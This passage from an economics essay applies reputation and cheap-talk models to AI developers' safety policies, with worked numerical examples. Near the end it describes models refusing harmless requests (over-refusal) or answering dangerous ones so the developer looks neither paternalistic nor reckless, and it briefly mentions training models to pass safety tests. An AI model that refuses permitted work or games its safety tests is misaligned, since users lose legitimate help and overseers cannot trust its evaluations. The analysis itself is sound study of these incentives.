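| Separation on one, catering on the other | strict, permissive | permissive, permissive | strict type 2 − C; permissive type 2 | never | δ/(1 − δ) ≤ C ≤ δ(2 − λ) |

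The last two rows show the versions that favor the permissive audience. Each has a mirror image that favors the safety-seeking audience, and in the mirror image of the last row the upper limit is δ(1 + λ). Neither kind is possible with the example's numbers, because the fourth row requires 1.1 to be at most 0.54 and the fifth can arise only when δ is below one half.

With these numbers, the developer can earn 2.4 under common observation and earns 1.3 under separate observation, compared with 2 without reputational concerns. When δ = 0.9 and C is between 0.9 and 18, none of the equilibria in the table exists under separate observation, because catering is too expensive and honesty is not believable. Bar-Isaac and Deb acknowledge that an equilibrium of the kind they study may not exist. A developer in that range would probably have to behave unpredictably, and the table does not show what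 it would earn.

This result is harsher than any in Farrell and Gibbons's model, where listeners could always ignore the speaker. When audiences observe a developer separately, it cannot fall back on having no reputation, because they expect it to cater to them and pay accordingly. The result also differs from the honest mechanic's case, where customers see the repair but cannot judge it. The developer's audiences could easily judge its conduct if they saw all of it, so *Horizontal reputation* attributes this form of bad reputation to "partial observation of actions".

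Oddly, a developer under separate observation can benefit when catering would do it more harm. If a strict developer's engineers would resign in large numbers over a permissive contract, its C is high, and the safety-seeking audience has less reason to suspect that it has secretly signed one. This helps only if the audience knows the engineers would resign.

### Giving up one of the audiences

A developer would choose common observation, where both audiences see everything it does, if it could. Bar-Isaac and Deb suggest that when it can't, it may do better to stop taking money from one of them. Outsiders may find this commitment easier to check than the safeguards themselves, since it is often easier to find out who a company's customers are than how each product behaves.

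A strict developer that knows its type does best to accept money only from the safety-seeking audience, which reveals its type. It can then charge 2 per period and run the strict policy everywhere at no cost, whereas it would earn 1.3 by catering to both audiences.

A young company may have to choose its customers before it knows its type, because it has not yet hired its staff or learned which safeguards it will find cheap to run. Suppose it thinks, as its audiences do, that it will turn out to be strict with probability λ, and it commits to the safety-seeking audience. If it turns out to be strict, it runs strict policies everywhere. If it turns out to be permissive, it pays C to keep the chatbot strict and does what it likes with the product that the safety-seeking audience cannot see. That audience foresees both possibilities and pays 2λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + λ. After subtracting the expected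 cost of catering, the developer expects to earn

1 + λ − (1 − λ)C.

Committing to the safety-seeking audience is worth more than serving both, which yields 2 − C, when λ is above 1/(1 + C), or 0.59 in the example. At λ = 0.7, committing is worth 1.49 per period, against 1.3 for serving both. At λ = 0.5 it is worth 1.15. Because the model is symmetrical, a developer that puts its chance of being strict below 0.41 would do best to commit to the permissive audience, and one that puts it between 0.41 and 0.59 would do best to serve both. When catering costs less, the developer has to be surer before committing, and at C = 0.2 the threshold rises to 0.83.

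Even a focused developer doesn't earn the full 2 unless everyone is sure of its type. Giving up the other audience's money removes only one reason to cater to that audience. The safety-seeking audience still cannot see the second product and allows for the chance that the developer is permissive there.

The advice also applies only under separate observation. Under common observation, a developer that dropped an audience would give up a possible 2.4 for 2. An earlier version of the work, *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2012), emphasized that two audiences tend to push a firm toward a compromise, while a single audience leads it to cater to that audience or to separate. So a developer that gives up its safety-seeking customers loses its main commercial reason for moderation, and its safeguards would probably become weaker than under any compromise.

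### How much depends on the assumptions

Under common observation, adding commitment types to this model has the same effect as in the standard theory. A sufficiently patient developer can count on nearly the best income it could get by binding itself, which in the example is 2.4, from compromise. This removes much of the uncertainty about which equilibrium will arise.

Commitment types do not help under separate observation, because an audience that sees a compromise on the chatbot cannot tell whether the developer is also compromising in its contracts. If the audiences expected compromise on both products, a strict developer could still raise its income to 3.2 by making only the chatbot strict. If they expected a strict developer to be strict everywhere, it could secretly loosen the contract model and earn 3.3, with 2 from the safety-seeking audience and 2 − 0.7 from the permissive one.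 Bar-Isaac and Deb point out that this is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's results, because an audience can never tell the different courses of conduct apart.

Compromise also depends on how long the relationship lasts. With only two periods, it fails even under common observation. In the second period, each type takes the action that costs it nothing, and the audiences together pay 2 whatever they believe, so a developer gains nothing by spending 0.8 in the first period to keep them unsure. The same reasoning works backward from any known final date. A compromise on safeguards might therefore break down early if a developer knew that it would be sold, or that a regulator would take over the decision, in a particular year.

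An uncertain end is less damaging because it works like a lower discount factor, δ. In the example, compromise survives if δ is at least two thirds. A 30% chance in each period that the relationship will end would lower δ from 0.9 to 0.63, just below that threshold.

The assumption that matters most for AI developers is that each audience pays according to what it expects from both products. This describes shareholders, who own part of the whole company, better than ordinary customers, who pay for the product they buy. Bar-Isaac and Deb therefore considered audiences that pay only for the product directed at them. In that case, compromise is still impossible under separate observation, but catering can now be an equilibrium under common observation too, and it can be the best outcome for the firm.

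In the example, suppose the safety-seeking audience pays only for the chatbot and the permissive audience only for the contract model. Catering to both then means selling each the version it wants, which earns 1 + 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. A developer that runs its own preferred policy everywhere satisfies only one audience and earns 1, and one that compromises on both products earns 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8. A hospital that buys a strict medical assistant may not care what the same company supplies to professional security testers. Officials who worry about a cyberattack would care, and so would many of the company's own safety staff. Whether two-sided conduct damages a developer's reputation depends on how much of its money and goodwill comes from audiences that care what it supplies to others.

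Real audiences probably also see some, but not all, of what a developer does elsewhere. Bar-Isaac and Deb report that if each audience sees the other product's policy only some of the time, the results mix the two extreme cases and add nothing qualitatively new. They do not say how often an audience must see the other policy before compromise becomes possible.

Their equilibria are also restricted to Markov perfect ones, in which conduct depends only on the audiences' current beliefs. Customers who already know the developer's type therefore can't punish it for breaking a promise, whereas in the simple model a breach ended trust for good. Wolitzky considers the restriction acceptable for describing a market, but a poor basis for claiming that a particular equilibrium must occur. So the comparison between common and separate observation is more reliable for explaining developers' incentives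 than for forecasting their earnings.

A developer can do worse in bargaining when everyone sees its concessions. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player that negotiates with two others at the same time. Any of the three may be a stubborn type that never gives way. All concessions are public, so if the central player gives way in one negotiation, the player in the other learns that it is not stubborn. This changes the outcome only if one of the outside players initially has the strongest reputation for stubbornness of the three. In that case the central player never does better than in separate negotiations and can do worse. A developer negotiating its usage restrictions with a defense ministry and a group of hospitals might therefore have reason to keep the talks separate, even if it would gain from letting both see the safeguards it finally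 adopts.

### Who is left out of the calculation

Bar-Isaac and Deb describe reputation under common observation as "necessarily efficient", meaning that the firm earns more than it would in a single period. Because the audiences in their model pay exactly what the service is worth to them, the firm's income equals the total gain to everyone. If the audiences paid less than the service was worth to them, they would share in the gain.

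These economic models count only the audiences that pay the firm, such as customers and investors. Most people who would suffer from a cyberattack carried out with an AI model's help are neither customers of its developer nor investors in it. Officials who want safety may speak for them, and the economic models can treat an official's goodwill as a kind of payment, but officials represent these people only to the extent that they value their safety as much as the people themselves do.

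Including these people can reverse the ranking. Suppose that, on each product, the permissive policy does outsiders harm worth 1, the compromise does half as much and the strict policy does none. Suppose 80% of developers are the strict type. Under honest separation, the other 20% run the permissive policy on both their products, so the average harm is 0.4 per developer and the total gain is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. If all developers compromise on both products, the harm is 1 per developer and the total gain is only 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Compromise is more profitable, but it leads the strict majority to weaken safeguards that they would have kept without being paid to.

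If only half of developers were strict, honest separation would do as much harm as compromise, and compromise would be better overall. Catering to both audiences is worse than compromise in either case, because every developer still offers one permissive product, which does harm of 1, and the arrangement brings in only 1.3. These harm figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for most AI safeguards. The most important figure is the harm done by compromise. If partly removing a safeguard lets through most of the misuse that fully removing it would, an arrangement that suits the developer and both its audiences may still be bad for everyone else.

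## When honest advice looks biased

Reputation can also distort what a developer says when everyone in its audience wants the same thing it does. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who shares the listener's aims but may still mislead him because he suspects she is biased.

In Morris's opening example, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. She is not racist, but racists also oppose affirmative action, so a policymaker who hears her advice will think it more likely that she is racist. He will then give less weight to what she says on other subjects. She cares only about good decisions, now and in the future, but she may recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken to protect her later influence.

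### The two-period argument

Suppose a developer advises an official on how strictly to restrict a new AI capability, which is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The developer's tests are correct with probability 3/4, and the developer tells the official either "restrict" or "release". This is cheap talk, because the official cannot check the tests. He then chooses a level of restriction between 0 and 1, where the right level is 1 if the capability is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. His loss is the square of his error, so he does best to set the level equal to the probability he assigns to danger. Afterwards everyone learns whether the capability was dangerous, and the two face a second, unrelated decision.

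The official believes there is a 0.7 probability that the developer is unbiased, meaning that it shares his aims. A biased developer wants as much restriction as possible whatever its tests show, perhaps because restrictions would hold back its rivals.

The second period is the last, so neither type of developer has a reputation to protect. An unbiased developer reports its results, and a biased one says "restrict" whatever its results. The official's response to a warning depends on how far he trusts the developer. He sets the level at 0.75 if he is sure it is unbiased, 0.63 if he puts the probability that it is unbiased at 0.7, and 0.5 if he is sure it is biased. An unbiased developer therefore wants as much trust as possible going into the second period.

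Now take the first period, and suppose again that an unbiased developer tells the truth and a biased one always says "restrict". Since the two states are equally likely, the unbiased developer says "restrict" half the time. After hearing it, the official's belief that the developer is unbiased is

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.35/0.65 = 0.54.

After hearing "release", which a biased developer never says, his belief is 1.

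If the capability later proves dangerous, his belief that the developer is unbiased recovers only to 0.64, and if it proves safe, his belief falls to 0.37. Even a correct warning leaves the developer less trusted than before, because a biased developer warns in every dangerous case and an unbiased one in only three quarters of them. A biased developer that cares about the future may sometimes say "release" to gain trust, but Morris shows that a warning, right or wrong, still lowers the developer's reputation in every equilibrium where advice is informative.

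### How much reputation must be worth

If an unbiased developer's tests point to danger and it reports this, the official sets the level at 0.63, fairly close to the 0.75 the developer thinks right. If the developer says "release" instead, the official sets the level at 0.25. Lying therefore adds 0.25 − 0.013 = 0.237 to the expected loss from this decision.

In return, the developer enters the next period fully trusted. If trust matters only because it improves the next decision, lying is worthwhile only when that decision is about 21 times as important as the present one. The figure is high because losing trust does little harm in this example. An official whose belief has fallen to 0.64 still responds to a warning by setting the level at 0.62.

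Reputation may also bring direct rewards, such as being hired again, and Morris's conclusions hold for any reward that rises with reputation. Suppose the developer gains V if the official is certain it is unbiased, nothing if the official is certain it is biased, and a proportionate share of V for beliefs in between. The developer expects its tests to be right three times in four, so it expects a truthful warning to leave the official's belief that it is unbiased at 0.57. Telling the truth therefore loses it 0.43V, and it does better by lying once V is above 0.55. This threshold is a little over twice the 0.25 that the official would lose on average by deciding without advice.

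Pandering means choosing what the audience expects of a good type while knowing it is wrong. The official will anticipate this, which makes pandering more tempting. Suppose an unbiased developer suppressed half of its warnings, while a biased one, caring mainly about the present, still warned every time. "Release" would then reassure the official less, and he would set the level at 0.42 instead of 0.25. A larger share of the warnings he heard would come from biased developers, so even a correct warning would lower his belief that the developer is unbiased to 0.47. A lie would now change his decision less, and a truthful warning would lose the developer more trust. Lying would therefore become worthwhile for an unbiased developer once the next decision was 5 times as important as the present one, instead of 21 times.

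Morris proves that if the future matters enough to the unbiased developer, first-period advice conveys no information. If it did convey some, the unbiased developer would have to give some warnings, and it would do so only if it lost almost no trust by warning. That requires the biased and unbiased types to warn about equally often. But then a biased developer would also lose almost no trust by warning, so it would warn every time, and the two types would no longer warn about equally often. The only equilibrium left is one in which the official ignores the advice, so the unbiased developer's concern for its reputation prevents it from showing that it is unbiased.

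An official can end up worse off for remembering a developer's past advice. If a new official who knew nothing of the past made each decision, truthful advice from a developer trusted at 0.7 would leave an average loss of 0.216 each time. If the same official makes both decisions and concern for reputation silences the developer, his loss is 0.25 on the first and still 0.216 on the second. When reputation matters less, memory helps him, because an unbiased developer tells the truth anyway, a biased one may hold back some false warnings, and he learns something about which kind he is dealing with.

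A longer relationship does not reliably solve the problem. An unbiased developer that always told the truth would eventually earn a good reputation, but a patient one loses little by lying early to earn that reputation sooner. Morris shows that even an extremely patient adviser may be unwilling to tell the truth every time in an endless version of the game.

Laboratory evidence supports the basic incentive. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had subjects recommend one of two options to a listener who could also reject both. When listeners were unsure whether the expert earned more from one option, unbiased experts tended to recommend the other. Listeners did not discount this advice enough. The experiment had only one period, so experts who looked biased risked immediate refusal, and even the unbiased ones wanted to make a sale. In an experiment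 where experts wanted to look competent, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that evaluators gave too much credit for accurate reports, which reduced the incentive to misreport. If officials make the same mistake, developers may be more candid than Morris's model predicts.

### Taking the unpopular line to look sincere

In Morris's model, an unbiased developer's unpopular warning is sincere, because such a developer never says "restrict" when its tests point to safety. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that when experts have longer careers, even an unbiased one may give an unpopular warning that its evidence doesn't support.

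They add a third period and a third type of expert, a commitment type that always reports the truth. Their experts also know the true state for certain. Suppose that 60% of developers are this truthful type, 20% are biased toward restriction, and 20% are unbiased but willing to lie for later influence. The capability in the first period is safe. The biased developers want to pass for truthful ones, so 90% of them say "release". The unbiased developers all say "restrict", which is false.

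When the official learns that the capability was safe, he puts the probability that a developer is unbiased at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02) = 0.91 if it said "restrict", but at only 0.6/(0.6 + 0.18) = 0.77 if it correctly said "release". The false warning earns more trust than the truth because most biased developers said "release". The official ignores the unbiased developer's advice in the second period, but he trusts it in the third.

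These shares form an equilibrium with the payoffs of the welfare example in their 2014 working paper if the developers weigh the three decisions in a particular way. The unbiased developer must care almost only about the third decision. The biased one must care very little about the first, and two-thirds as much about the third as about the second. The official can even gain from the false warning, because it separates biased from unbiased developers early.

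The effect requires more than two periods. Chen and Ishida's main result also requires that truthful types be common, that the last decision matter a great deal, and that the possible benefit from acting on a real danger be unlimited. Because these conditions are demanding, the result is better read as a counterexample than as a forecast. It shows that a developer's willingness to say something unwelcome does not prove that it is sincere.

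### Evidence that an outsider can check

Morris assumes that the adviser's knowledge is soft, like an expert's judgment, and cannot be proved. He notes that if the adviser could later prove what it had seen, concern for its reputation could keep it honest. AI developers often do have checkable evidence, such as a record of an attack that a model carried out in a test. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that those who hold such evidence may still suppress it. Outsiders can check published evidence, but they cannot tell whether a silent developer has any.

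In Orzach's model, the agent can withhold evidence but cannot fabricate it. One type of agent may be more likely to find evidence, for instance because biased agents look harder. Suppose a developer is unbiased with probability 0.7, and that unbiased developers find conclusive evidence 30% of the time and biased ones 60%. If both types published everything they found, observers' estimate of the probability that a developer is unbiased would fall from 0.7 to 0.21/0.39 = 0.54 after it published evidence, and rise to 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 after it published nothing. A developer that cares enough about its reputation would then withhold the evidence. In one of Orzach's examples, neither type reveals the evidence, even though both types and the listener would want to act on it.

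If unbiased developers are more likely than biased ones to find the evidence, publishing it improves a developer's reputation. Then, if developers care enough about their reputation, both types publish everything they find.

If developers commit in advance, the result no longer depends on who finds more. Suppose each developer announces its disclosure policy before it runs the tests, and outsiders can see whether it follows the policy. In one equilibrium, outsiders take any policy short of full disclosure as a sign of bias. Publishing evidence of danger can still lower trust in a developer, to 0.54 in the example, but a policy of withholding it would lower trust further, because outsiders would be sure the developer was biased. Orzach proves that if agents care enough about reputation, both types commit to full disclosure and the listener decides as well as if he had seen the evidence himself.

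Commitment can hurt the listener when reputation matters little, because a biased agent can then bind itself to a selective policy that misleads the listener more effectively. Researchers can rarely bind themselves alone, so Orzach suggests that a sponsor or journal enforce the plan. For an AI developer, an outside evaluator could hold a list of planned tests and publish the result of every test on it.

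The evaluator would also need to know about any unlisted tests. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and reveal only the results it likes. If selective disclosure could help the sender, and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more experiments the sender can run, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than it would if it could truly commit. A developer that promises to publish one safety test, but may have run twenty, could have the same problem.

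### Risk warnings in both directions

Officials rely on AI developers for advice because developers know their own models best. Buhai (2025) lists AI safety labs, credit rating agencies and financial analysts among the intermediaries that supply information for major decisions.

Some critics suspect AI developers of exaggerating danger to win attention or burden their rivals. If an official shares this suspicion, as in the worked example above, a developer's honest warnings make the official trust it less, so it has reason to play down real dangers. The official should then be wary of its reassurances as well as its warnings, because even an unbiased developer may be understating the danger.

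If the official suspects the developer of hiding danger to sell its product, the same numbers apply with the recommendations swapped. "Release" lowers his belief that the developer is unbiased to 0.54, and "restrict" raises it to 1. An unbiased developer whose tests find nothing wrong then has reason to recommend restrictions anyway. The public gets safeguards it does not need, and the official learns to give warnings less weight.

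The two suspicions may also affect hard evidence differently, if developers search hardest for the evidence that suits them. A developer that wants to exaggerate danger would search eagerly for alarming results, so publishing one looks suspicious. Publishing one is reassuring when the suspicion is concealment, because a developer that wanted to hide danger would not have searched for it. Reputation alone may then be enough to get developers suspected of concealment to publish evidence of danger, whereas those suspected of exaggeration would need to make a commitment in advance.

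All this assumes that an unbiased developer wants exactly what the official wants. A company that earns money from releases has a further reason to play down danger. An official's suspicion that the company is concealing danger might partly offset that motive, while suspicion that it is exaggerating would give it even more reason to play danger down.

### When two audiences hold opposite suspicions

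A developer may face both suspicions at once. Morris briefly considers a single listener who thinks an adviser might be biased in either direction. If an official assigns a 0.7 probability to the developer being unbiased and 0.15 to each bias, both "restrict" and "release" leave his belief that it is unbiased at 0.7 until he learns the truth. That belief then rises to 0.78 if the advice was right and falls to 0.54 if it was wrong. Morris finds that truthful advice is always an equilibrium in this case, because neither recommendation makes the developer look biased and accurate advice earns trust.

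His model has one listener with two suspicions, and extending it to two audiences with one suspicion each is an inference that he did not analyse. Suppose one audience suspects the developer of exaggeration and the other suspects it of concealment. Each assigns a probability of 0.7 to the developer being unbiased, and both hear the same statement. The developer's tests point to danger. The table shows the probability of being unbiased that the developer can expect each audience to assign it once the truth is known.

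| Statement | Audience suspecting exaggeration | Audience suspecting concealment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Restrict" (true to the tests) | 0.57 | 1 | 1.57 |
| "Release" (false) | 1 | 0.44 | 1.44 |

A truthful warning loses the developer some trust with one audience but gains it more with the other. A lie would do its reputation more harm than the truth, because the developer expects the outcome to contradict the lie. If both audiences' trust is worth the same, reputation favors honesty, however much the future matters. The developer is tempted to lie only if the trust of the audience that suspects exaggeration is worth more than about 1.3 times the other's, and even then the gain has to exceed the harm done by bad decisions now. The effect resembles mutual discipline in Farrell and Gibbons's model and, like it, depends on the statement being public. In private, the developer would be tempted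 to tell each audience whatever eased that audience's suspicion.

The offset also depends on audiences rewarding the developer in proportion to their trust in it. Loury (2026) argues in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that they do not. He argues that when several audiences hear the same words, the harshest one sets the speaker's risk, because being classed as the wrong sort of person does lasting damage. Suppose each of the developer's two audiences stops dealing with it once its belief falls below 0.6. Either statement would immediately lose the developer one audience, whose belief would drop to 0.54. Saying nothing would keep both at 0.7, as long as biased developers were as likely as unbiased ones to stay silent.

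Opposite suspicions could therefore lead to silence instead of candour. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) presents uncertainty about the audience's preferences as a reason why firms may stay silent, despite the usual argument that they will disclose. In that argument, the firm with the best news discloses it, then the firm with the next best, until any firm that says nothing looks bad. A developer that does not know which audience will judge it more severely faces a similar uncertainty.

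Even if the developer speaks, its statement may be less precise than its evidence. Morris warns that his result for opposite biases depends on there being only two possible signals. With a finer scale, he expects advisers to cluster in the middle, away from the extremes that biased advisers favor. A developer asked to rate a danger from 1 to 10 might then answer 5 whether its tests pointed to 3 or to 8.

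## When avoiding a bad reputation means doing the wrong thing

In Morris's model, the pandering adviser only gives advice, and the official still makes the decision. The danger is greater when customers pay a firm to decide for them, because they can protect themselves from a bad decision only by staying away. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models such a firm and shows that its concern to look honest can eliminate all the gains from trade, even when it wants exactly what its customers want.

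### The mechanic and the fifth engine

A mechanic serves a long line of motorists, each of whom visits once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic learns which. The right repair gives the motorist a payoff of u, and the wrong one gives him −w. Because w is larger than u, a repair chosen without regard to the diagnosis has a negative expected payoff, so a motorist who expects one does better to stay away and get zero. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic made, but not his diagnoses or whether the repairs were right.

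An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist and earns zero when nobody hires him. A bad mechanic is a commitment type, meaning he replaces the engine in every car.

Suppose a motorist gains u = 1 from the right repair and loses w = 2 from the wrong one. The bad mechanic makes the right repair half the time, so hiring him is worth (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. If honest mechanics always make the right repair, a motorist who puts the probability of a bad one at μ expects to gain (1 − μ) − 0.5μ. This is negative when μ is above two thirds, so motorists leave once μ passes that point.

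A tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, because a bad one never does tune-ups. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. The table starts from a 10% belief that he is bad. For hiring him to be worthwhile, an honest mechanic would have to replace engines that need replacing at least as often as the last column shows.

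| Engine replacements in a row | Belief that he is bad | Needed replacements he must make |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 37% |
| 1 | 18% | 41% |
| 2 | 31% | 48% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |
| 4 | 64% | 93% |
| 5 | 78% | hiring never pays |

Now suppose that an honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row and the next car needs one too. If he replaces it, he gains u today, but the belief rises to 78% and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses w today but proves that he is honest, and he earns u in every later period. Weighting today by 1 − δ and the future by δ, the tune-up is better when

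−(1 − δ)w + δu > (1 − δ)u, which rearranges to δ > (u + w)/(2u + w).

In the example, the threshold for δ is 3/4. The wrong repair leaves the mechanic 3 worse off today, because he loses 2 instead of gaining 1. At δ = 0.9, the later periods are worth 9 to him, so he does the tune-up even though he knows the car needs a new engine.

The motorist can work this out too. He expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a bad one, whatever the car needs. Hiring is worth −0.5 to him either way, so he stays away even though he thinks there is a 36% chance that the mechanic is honest. Motorists therefore leave after four replacements instead of five. An honest mechanic then avoids the fourth replacement, so motorists leave after three. This repeats for each earlier replacement, until the first motorist refuses to hire a mechanic he thinks is 90% likely to be honest. If motorists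 initially thought there was only a 1% chance that the mechanic was bad, it would take eight replacements to drive them away, but the same reasoning would still lead the first motorist to refuse.

The mechanic cannot stay in business by pandering only some of the time. After four replacements, he would have to make the next needed replacement at least 93% of the time to be worth hiring. But making it would end his business, so he would rather never make it. Wolitzky uses a general version of this argument to prove that nobody ever hires the mechanic if δ is above the threshold, in equilibria where motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that restriction, motorists may sometimes hire him, but his average payoff still falls toward zero as δ approaches 1.

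If motorists knew nothing of past repairs, an honest mechanic would have no reputation to protect and would make the right repair every time. Each motorist would gain 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 on average. If motorists can see the repair record, that gain falls to zero. Economists call this bad reputation, meaning that a firm's concern for its reputation leaves both the firm and its customers worse off. Here it involves a reversal and a collapse. In a reversal, reputation comes to reward the conduct it was meant to deter, as when a mechanic does a needless tune-up to prove he is honest. In a collapse, customers stop dealing with the firm.

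### What makes a reputation bad

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identified the features of the mechanic's market that produce this result in *When is reputation bad?* Customers must be free to stay away, and must do so unless they think the firm is likely enough to behave in a way they welcome. There must also be a bad signal, such as an engine replacement, that the bad type's conduct produces more often than any other conduct does.

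The most important condition is that every welcome action sometimes produces the bad signal, while some unwelcome action produces it less often. Ely and colleagues call the unwelcome action a temptation. The mechanic's temptation is to do tune-ups on every car. This tempts him because it protects his future business, even though he earns less from it today.

Finally, firms committed to good conduct must be rare. It must also be true either that nothing worse can happen to the firm than losing its customers, or that customers can see only two possible signals. When all these conditions hold, a very patient firm earns little more than it would if nobody dealt with it. The proof resembles the one behind Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee. Each bad signal is a surprise that makes customers think the firm is more likely to be the bad type, so they can see only a limited number before they leave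 for good.

Ely and colleagues give a simple test for the many experts who diagnose a situation and then choose what to do about it. If the other conditions hold and outcomes reveal the diagnosis only imperfectly, reputation is bad when there is a decision that every acceptable policy makes in some situations but not in others. An acceptable mechanic, for example, replaces some engines but not all. A doctor who sometimes has to recommend surgery could be in the same position.

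Bad reputation can also arise without expert advice. In another of their examples, a teacher can teach well or badly and can run the student evaluations honestly or manipulate them. Teaching well and running honest evaluations produces a good evaluation 90% of the time, while manipulation guarantees one. For each student, teaching well lowers the teacher's payoff by 1, a good evaluation raises it by 2 and manipulation lowers it by 3. A teacher who taught only once would teach well, for a payoff of 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 per student. But if there is a small chance that the teacher is a bad type, a patient ordinary teacher is tempted to manipulate the evaluations, and then has no reason to teach well. Students foresee this and don't enrol. An AI developer that can train its models to pass its safety tests might face a similar temptation.

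Stackelberg types, which here always make the right repair, help the mechanic only if they are common. In the example, motorists who put more than a one-third probability on a Stackelberg type will hire the mechanic no matter what the ordinary honest type does. An honest mechanic can then prove he is not bad by doing a tune-up on his first car, whatever it needs, and earn 1 in every later period. At δ = 0.9 his average payoff is at least 0.85.

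If 10% of mechanics are bad, Ely and colleagues' theorem guarantees the bad outcome when Stackelberg types make up no more than about 3%. Between 3% and one third, the theorem gives no guarantee. When both types are very rare, the bad outcome can be guaranteed even if Stackelberg types outnumber bad ones, for example with seven Stackelberg types and one bad mechanic in a million. A slight chance of meeting a Stackelberg type doesn't remove the ordinary mechanic's wish to show that he isn't bad.

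### What can stop trust from failing

If customers can see the firm's actual conduct, the conditions for bad reputation do not hold. A motorist who saw every diagnosis as well as every repair would not think worse of a mechanic for replacing a worn-out engine.

Seeing only the results is less reliable. Suppose motorists learn whether each repaired car works, and an honest mechanic misdiagnoses 5% of cars. A successful engine replacement is almost as likely from an honest mechanic as from a bad one, so it raises the odds that he is bad by only about 5%. It would take more than fifty successful replacements in a row to drive motorists away. One failed replacement multiplies the odds by 20, raising the probability that he is bad from 10% to 69%.

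Ely and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient mechanic still earns almost nothing if information about results is imperfect. But for any given level of patience (δ), their upper limit on his earnings becomes too loose to be informative as errors become rare. A collapse would also require the first motorist to reason backward from a run of more than fifty engines, which few real customers would do.

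A firm can also prove its honesty by giving customers money. Ely and colleagues let the mechanic give away money along with the repair. If the gift is large enough to make hiring him worthwhile whatever repair he chooses, an honest mechanic can show his first customer that he is not the bad type by making the gift. This works because the bad type in their model never gives money away. A bad mechanic who weighed gains against losses might copy the gift if future business were worth more to him than the gift.

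Customers can deter pandering if they can do something worse to the firm than leave. In one of Ely and colleagues' examples, pandering has a one-half chance of producing a particular signal, after which customers treat the firm in a way that gives it a payoff of −2 in every period. Honest conduct at worst drives customers away, which gives the firm a payoff of zero, so it doesn't pander. This punishment works only if it follows a signal that pandering produces more often than honesty does. Motorists who see only the repair couldn't punish pandering this way, because a needless tune-up looks just like a needed one, and punishing tune-ups would also punish honest mechanics.

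Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can also be avoided when everyone involved, including the customers, has long-run objectives. One likely reason is that a customer who expects to come back benefits from learning what kind of firm he is dealing with, so he may keep buying after a run of bad signals. In the standard theory, by contrast, long-lived customers can undermine a firm's good reputation.

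But a lasting relationship is not always enough. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell model a principal who can try out an expert or choose a safe alternative. Only a good expert can produce anything of value, but every expert wants the trial to last as long as possible. They find that the expert's reputational incentives can be too strong unless both sides settle on extremely inefficient conduct.

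Forgetting the past can protect trust, but it may leave customers knowing too little. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* changes the mechanic's game so that motorists see only recent periods. In its example, motorists who see only the last four repairs can never become more than 64% sure that a mechanic is bad. They always hire, so an honest mechanic has no reason to pander, but bad mechanics stay in business forever. With a longer memory, bad signals lead motorists to stay away, and later motorists see that nobody hired the mechanic and stay away too, which keeps the pattern going. No fixed length of memory gives motorists useful information without tempting the mechanic to pander, but "fading memory" does. Each motorist sees a random sample of past periods, in which older periods are less likely to appear. A review website could show its reviews this way.

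People may also pander less than the theory predicts. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which short-lived players could sometimes see a long-lived player's past choices. Reputation could help or hurt the long-lived player, but it seldom hurt, and it helped less than the theory implied. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, long-lived players usually acted on that concern. This is good evidence against expecting collapse wherever the model's conditions hold, but weaker evidence about companies, where the people who set a refusal policy never meet the customers it affects and may answer to managers who care mainly about sales.

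### Two ways for an AI developer to pander

In the AI version of the model, a developer takes the mechanic's place, and the diagnosis is its judgment of whether a borderline category of request is dangerous. Suppose each new release determines whether the AI answers requests in one such category, for example requests to explain how a newly found software flaw works. Each category is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and the developer knows which from its own records of misuse. Its customers are companies that build products on the AI, and they see only whether it answers. They want it to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, and their gains and losses are the same as the motorist's.

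If customers fear that the developer is paternalistic, the bad type is a developer that refuses requests in every borderline category. Each refusal then makes customers more suspicious, as each engine replacement did. After four refusals in a row, customers are 64% sure that the developer is paternalistic, and a fifth would drive them away. A patient developer therefore answers requests in the fifth category even if it knows they are dangerous.

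If customers fear that the developer is reckless, the bad type is one that answers everything, so each answer counts against the developer. After four answers in a row, an honest developer refuses a harmless category to show that it can refuse. This is one possible explanation for why models refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) even when the developer knows they are harmless.

Pandering to the two fears harms different people. A needless refusal hurts the customer, so customers who expect needless refusals have a reason to leave, as the motorists did. A dangerous answer often harms outsiders instead. Suppose that customers lose nothing when the model answers a dangerous request, and that they value every answer. One of the conditions for bad reputation then fails, because answering everything pleases customers and never produces a refusal. The developer keeps its customers by answering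 everything, and the collapse does not happen. The reversal remains, and it may last longer because it is profitable.

A fear of looking paternalistic should therefore cause collapse mainly among customers who would themselves be harmed by a dangerous answer, such as a bank whose chatbot might help a fraudster. Among other customers, it is more likely to cause loosening that none of them complains about.

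### Which of the conditions AI products meet

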